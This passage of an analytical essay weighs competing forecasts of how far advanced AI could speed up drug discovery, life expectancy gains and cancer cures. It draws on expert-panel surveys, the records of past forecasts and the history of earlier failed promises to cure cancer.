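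In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (March 2025), the philosopher Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse make the broader forecast that advanced AI is likely to drive a century of technological progress in less than a decade. They base this on their estimate that human research effort grows by about 4% a year, while the combined research effort of all AI systems would grow about 25-fold a year if the trends of early 2025 continued. Total research effort would then rise sharply soon after AI did as much research as people.

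With their λ of 3/4, progress becomes ten times as fast when research effort increases about 22-fold. That increase would take roughly a year from the point where AI and people contribute equally. This calculation leaves out the possibility that discoveries get harder, and it assumes that so many researchers can divide the work usefully, which Trammell questions.

MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the fastest progress in fields where researchers can rely on reasoning or simulation, such as mathematics and computational biology, and slower progress where experiments are slow or expensive. Drug development is one of their two examples of a slow field, so they appear to expect less progress on new medicines than Amodei does, although their headline claim sounds like his.

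### What a panel of experts expects

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) asks a large group for numerical forecasts every month. Its 339 experts include computer scientists, economists, people in the AI industry and policy researchers (Murphy, Rosenberg et al., 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). The panel also surveys the public and "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments.

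In August and September 2025, LEAP asked what share of sales of recently approved US drugs would come from AI-discovered drugs. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that the median expert forecast was 1.6% for 2027, 5% for 2030 and 25% for 2040. For 2040, the public's median was 15% and the superforecasters' was 45%. Among the experts, a quarter expected AI-discovered drugs to make up at least half of sales in 2040, and another quarter expected 10% or less.

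The question counts drugs discovered with AI methods available after 2022. A strict reading excludes zasocitinib and rentosertib, because their developers had both molecules by 2021. If a company designed a drug in 2023 and began human trials in 2025, ten years of clinical development would bring it to market in 2035. The 5% forecast for 2030 therefore already assumes that some drugs move much faster than the median.

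A share of sales is a poor measure of speed. If every chemist used AI, the share could reach 100% while regulators still approved about 50 drugs a year. Some panelists pointed out that one very popular drug could raise the share a lot. Others thought AI might mostly produce treatments for rare diseases, which would contribute little to sales. AI could then solve hundreds of separate medical problems without raising the share much.

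The panel's forecasts about health are more useful here. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* gives results from June and July 2026. LEAP asked for separate forecasts for different levels of AI progress by 2030. In the first LEAP survey, "rapid" progress meant AI that does years of research in days or weeks and independently develops new cancer cures.

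| Outcome | 2023 | Median expert, slow AI progress | Median expert, rapid AI progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria, in 2050 | 2.5 million | 1.65 million | 500,000 |
| US life expectancy, in 2100 | 79 years | 85 years | 95 years |

By these forecasts, rapid AI progress adds 16 years to life expectancy instead of 6, or 2.7 times as much. Deaths from the three infections fall by about 6% a year instead of 1.5%, about four times as fast. Neither ratio measures the speedup of research, because health also depends on income, behaviour and medical care. But the typical expert seems to expect AI to multiply health gains by three or four, even if it can do research extremely quickly.

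Many panelists doubted that AI-discovered treatments would do much about the three infections in the near term, because they blamed most of the deaths on poverty and weak health systems. Most tuberculosis has been curable with antibiotics since the 1950s, yet the disease still kills more than a million people a year. Several panelists thought AI might help more by reducing poverty than by finding new drugs.

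Amodei's own figure for life expectancy is far higher, at 150 years. AI for Less Suffering, a website that catalogues such claims, quotes his argument that life expectancy almost doubled in the 20th century, from about 40 years to 75, so it would be "on trend" for a compressed 21st century to double it again.

The trend he describes depends heavily on the starting date. Much of the early gain came from saving children. In 1915 about one in ten American babies died before their first birthday, compared with about one in 180 now, so medicine can't repeat that improvement. Between 1946 and 2023, US life expectancy rose by about 13 years. A century at that pace would add 17 years, bringing it to 96, almost exactly what the experts expect by 2100 with rapid AI. Reaching 150 would take a different kind of advance, such as a treatment that halves the speed of ageing from early in life.

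Marcus, in *F cancer*, calls claims of a doubled lifespan in the next decade deluded. Amodei's forecast is a little less extreme because his period starts later. A drug that slowed ageing could also exist long before official life expectancy reached 150, because that figure reflects the current death rates of people who are already old. Even so, the gap between a forecast of 95 in 2100 and one of 150 some decades earlier is too large to be explained by differences in definition.

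### Would a superintelligence have to wait?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares are best known for arguing that superintelligent AI would probably kill everyone. In *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they accept that minds thinking a thousand times as fast as people wouldn't necessarily produce technology a thousand times as fast. They compare this to a shopping trip, where a faster vehicle shortens only the travel, which is an instance of Amdahl's law.

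They then argue that the comparison is too pessimistic, because better thinking can reduce the need for tests. They list six ways this could happen, and most have a counterpart in medicine:

- Realise that existing observations already contain the answer, as some genetic studies did for drug targets.
- Find a faster test that is just as reliable. HIV researchers did this when they began to measure the amount of virus in the blood.
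- Run many quick tests that are individually less reliable, such as experiments on organoids.
- Test many things at once and untangle the results afterwards.
- Build something that does the experiments faster. Their example is a bacterium engineered to make every drug a researcher wants, so that the laboratory has to fill only one order.
- Prepare for all the likely answers and skip the test. Doctors do something similar when they start tuberculosis treatment with four drugs before they know which ones the bacteria resist.

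The supplement doesn't estimate how much time these methods would save, and its historical examples are mixed. The Human Genome Project finished in 13 years instead of the planned 15, a speedup of about 1.15, but researchers did most of the mapping in the last two years, with improved methods and equipment. The project had one well-defined goal, though, and each improvement in sequencing helped with all the remaining DNA.

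Yudkowsky and Soares also discuss Einstein's general theory of relativity. Astronomers first tested it on new data eight years after Einstein first predicted that gravity bends light. The theory already explained an oddity in Mercury's orbit, so a careful reasoner could have accepted it without waiting. Accepting a theory before new tests works best when a short set of equations makes precise predictions, and biologists have no comparable equations for a tumor.

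They often lack good data too. Transformer's *Why AI won’t cure cancer anytime soon* quotes the medicinal chemist Derek Lowe, who says the industry has a lot of old data but doesn't know how to clean it up, or whether anyone can. Researchers may never have recorded important details. Some measurements also destroy what they measure. Reading the contents of a tumor cell kills it, so researchers can't follow the same cell as it becomes resistant to a drug.

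The supplement's argument is stronger on what a superintelligence could build than on how soon patients would have a medicine. An AI making a new material or a weapon wouldn't need evidence that satisfies a regulator, and it could tolerate many failures. But doctors want to know whether a treatment is safe for a particular group of people over several years. Of the six methods, only a faster test would directly shorten that wait, although the others could reduce how many times people have to wait.

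### Data, incentives and a small economy

The physician Emilia Javorsky reaches nearly the opposite conclusion in an essay from March 2026. She proposes asking whether a lack of intelligence is holding back progress on each medical problem. If so, people should check whether existing AI can already help. If not, they should look for the actual obstacle. Her *AI vs Cancer summary* concludes that data, regulation and incentives, not intelligence, limit progress on such problems.

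Her summary says that biomedical knowledge has grown exponentially while cancer mortality and US drug approvals have stayed largely flat. The cancer comparison is misleading because the number of Americans who die of cancer each year has changed little while the population has grown and aged. At a given age, the risk of dying of cancer has fallen by about a third since 1991. Drug approvals have roughly doubled since the 2000s but have been fairly steady in recent years.

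Progress has been slow despite growing knowledge, perhaps because intelligence doesn't matter much, or perhaps because no person can make use of so many papers. If the second explanation is right, AI could help a great deal. Only about 7% of past drug programs aimed at a target with genetic support, even though such programs did much better. Companies might have chosen differently with better analysis or with better incentives, but we can't tell which from their record.

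The Future of Life Institute Podcast's *What AI Companies Get Wrong About Curing Cancer* says Javorsky sees realistic uses for AI in drug development, trials and medical paperwork. She mainly disputes the idea that superintelligence is necessary to cure cancer. She works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against a race to build superintelligence, and she told the Center for Humane Technology's *Why Superintelligence Won't Cure Cancer* that the promise of a cure can't justify the danger. That conclusion doesn't require the speedup to be small, since someone could expect AI to halve the time to a cure and still think the risk too high.

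Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) are sceptical for economic reasons. In *Medical AI isn’t the bottleneck to medical progress*, they argue that the world is too small and poor to support transformative medicine because it lacks the infrastructure. If they are right, AI would speed up medicine mostly by making everyone richer, which would pay for more laboratories, factories and clinics. They run a company that wants to automate work throughout the economy, so the argument also suits their business. It does fit the evidence that companies already have more promising drugs than they can afford to test, but more money wouldn't shorten a trial that has to follow patients for five years.

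Jacob Trefethen, who has led research funding at the foundation Open Philanthropy, also considers more than laboratory work. In a podcast episode for Works in Progress, he and Saloni Dattani follow drugs from discovery through testing and manufacturing to delivery. They find that AI could help in some places, but that biology, data and economics are still obstacles in others. Delivery matters most for forecasts of deaths, because a malaria cure available only in rich countries would barely change the number of malaria deaths.

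### What the disagreements are about

People who expect a large speedup and people who expect a small one disagree about five quantities.

| Quantity in dispute | Reason to expect a large speedup | Reason to expect a small one |
|---|---|---|
| Share of steps AI can take over | AI can direct laboratory staff and invent tools | Robots still struggle with animals and tissue |
| Time per disease that nobody can shorten | Very effective drugs need only short trials | Survival and side effects take years to observe |
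| Number of independent problems | A few broad discoveries help with most diseases | Each disease needs its own data and trials |
| Gain in success rates | AI could choose much better targets | AI-discovered drugs have shown no clear advantage in Phase 2 |
| Pace of institutional change | Governments are already reforming trials | Incentives and weak health systems change slowly |

The share of steps matters most for research that could happen largely on a computer. In Jones's model, AI has to take over about half of all human research tasks before a tenfold increase is possible. Part of this dispute is about timing. Transformer argues that robots won't be able to handle a wriggling mouse pup for years or decades, even if robotics advances at a superhuman pace. Amodei's forecast starts once AI is already very capable, and it allows the AI to ask people to do physical tasks such as holding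 a mouse.

Forecasters rarely estimate how many independent problems there are, although predictions of an end to all disease depend heavily on that number. Amodei's list of broad discoveries implies that it is small. Kimmel, the longevity researcher, emphasizes how long each problem takes. He told Transformer that nobody can practically scale up measurements of primate lifespan. However many ideas an AI had for drugs that slow ageing in monkeys, it would have to wait for the monkeys to age to learn which ones worked.

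LEAP's panelists drew opposite conclusions about success rates from the same evidence. Optimists cited the high share of AI-discovered drugs that pass Phase 1, while pessimists replied that these drugs had performed no better than usual in Phase 2. They also disagreed about politics. Some expected deregulation and bipartisan support for a faster FDA, while others thought disruption at the agency would delay approvals. Javorsky has a low opinion of superintelligence but shows some optimism about institutions, since her summary describes the present as a once-in-a-generation chance for reform.

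Many public promises can't conflict with any forecast because they have no date or no clear outcome. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, wrote in September 2025 that with 10 gigawatts of computing power, AI could "maybe" figure out how to cure cancer. The Argument lists similar statements, including one by the US energy secretary, Chris Wright, that AI could help turn most cancers into manageable conditions. Wright could be right even if AI never finds a cure, because patients with a manageable cancer may live with it for decades. Eric Kelsic, who runs the gene therapy company Dyno Therapeutics, told Transformer that AI won't cure cancer but will be a critical part of how people cure all disease.

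Other apparent conflicts are only differences in timing. Someone who says AI won't cure cancer soon and someone who expects most cancers to be gone ten years after powerful AI arrives could both be right if powerful AI arrives in 2035. High forecasts for biological discoveries can also be consistent with much lower forecasts for new drugs, because laboratories might make a century's worth of discoveries by 2038 while patients receive most of the resulting treatments in the 2040s.

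Amodei and Teslo still disagree about how long trials of the same excellent drug would take, and the difference could be several years for each disease. Amodei and the median LEAP expert also expect very different lifespans in worlds with very capable AI. The trial dispute will be easier to settle. If one AI-designed drug for a chronic disease went from first dose to approval in two years, that would be strong evidence for Amodei's view, while the lifespan forecasts will take decades to check.

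### Forecasters have underestimated AI

Most people have underestimated AI progress, which is one reason to take the higher forecasts seriously. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared predictions with the previous 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated it most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd's rule of thumb is that what company leaders predicted would happen within six months tended to happen within 6 to 18 months.

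Forecasters made their largest errors in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would not solve a problem like the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions in mathematics, until about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one of them in September 2026, 28 years ahead of that forecast. Alpöge and Claude proved another, the Riemann hypothesis, in November. The median LEAP expert expected AI to score 75% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics questions, by 2030. Todd reports that AI had scored 94% by September 2026.

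Short-range forecasts have done better. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?*, the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. Forecasters also came close on most other tests but were 20 percentage points too low on a cybersecurity test. Some people have been too optimistic. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared reality with the scenario they had helped to write and found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. They raised this estimate to about 75% in July.

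If forecasters underestimated AI, they may have underestimated its effect on medicine too. But medicine depends on how quickly the rest of the world responds as well as on what AI can do on a computer, and forecasters made their worst mistakes about AI's abilities on a computer. They did better on the world's response. Todd notes that most of them correctly expected no large effect on economic output or employment by now.

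Suppose experts in 2025 expected AI that excels at choosing drug targets to arrive in 2035, but it arrives in 2027. If trials still take ten years, its first drugs will reach patients in about 2037 rather than 2045. The experts would be wrong about that date by eight years, even if they were right that AI doesn't shorten trials. Forecasts for 2040 could therefore be much too low. Forecasts for 2030 have less room for error because nearly all the drugs that could reach the market by then are already in trials.

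The same correction doesn't apply to forecasts of life expectancy and deaths from infection, because LEAP asked panelists to assume rapid AI progress, however likely they thought it was. Todd's findings only suggest giving the rapid scenario more weight. In 2025, Murphy and colleagues found that the average expert gave that scenario a 23% chance by 2030. By spring 2026, both experts and superforecasters had raised their expectations of AI's impact, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

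It is also unclear which forecasters to trust about drugs. Superforecasters underestimated AI the most, but they were the most optimistic group about AI-discovered drugs, with a median forecast of 45% of sales in 2040. Todd's rule of thumb for company leaders, which stretches their timelines by a factor of one to three, would turn Amodei's 5 to 10 years into 5 to 30 years. A century of progress in 30 years would be a speedup of about 3, close to the expert panel's ratios. But the rule is hardly safer to apply here, because Todd derived it from short-range claims about AI itself.

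### Earlier promises to cure cancer

Predictions about cancer, by contrast, have usually been too optimistic. In December 1969, campaigners bought full-page newspaper advertisements telling President Nixon that he could cure cancer. The advertisements quoted Sidney Farber, a pioneer of chemotherapy, as saying "We are so close to a cure for cancer", and suggested trying to conquer the disease by 1976, the country's 200th birthday. In 1970, Congress passed a resolution with the same goal.

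Nixon signed the National Cancer Act in December 1971, after comparing curing cancer to splitting the atom and landing on the moon. The National Cancer Institute's budget roughly tripled in five years. Yet the age-adjusted US cancer death rate kept rising until 1991, largely because of smoking. It has since fallen by about a third, as fewer people smoked and doctors got better at finding and treating tumors.

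Later deadlines for curing cancer passed too. In 1998 *The New York Times* quoted James Watson, who helped discover the structure of DNA, as saying that a colleague would cure cancer in two years, although Watson disputed the quotation. In 2003 the director of the National Cancer Institute set a goal to eliminate suffering and death from cancer by 2015. In September 2016 Microsoft said it would "solve" cancer within ten years by treating it as a computing problem.

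IBM began selling its Watson system to help doctors choose cancer treatments. Three years later, an investigation by the health publication STAT, carried by KQED, found that Watson still had trouble learning about different forms of cancer and that only a few dozen hospitals had adopted it. Forecasts about AI have also been wrong for simpler medical tasks. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said people should stop training radiologists because software would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks the five-year forecast as missed.

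These failures are weaker evidence against today's forecasts than they look. People remember bold predictions that failed and forget cautious ones, and many of those who promised a cure were trying to raise money. None of them had AI that could prove famous theorems. Watson was far weaker than current models, so its difficulty with different cancers is weak evidence of how well these models would do.

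The history is more informative about cancer itself. Progress has varied widely between cancers, although Farber and the other campaigners spoke of one disease and one cure. About 90% of American children with acute lymphoblastic leukemia now survive for at least five years, up from fewer than 60% in the mid-1970s. For pancreatic cancer, five-year survival has risen from 3% to 13%.
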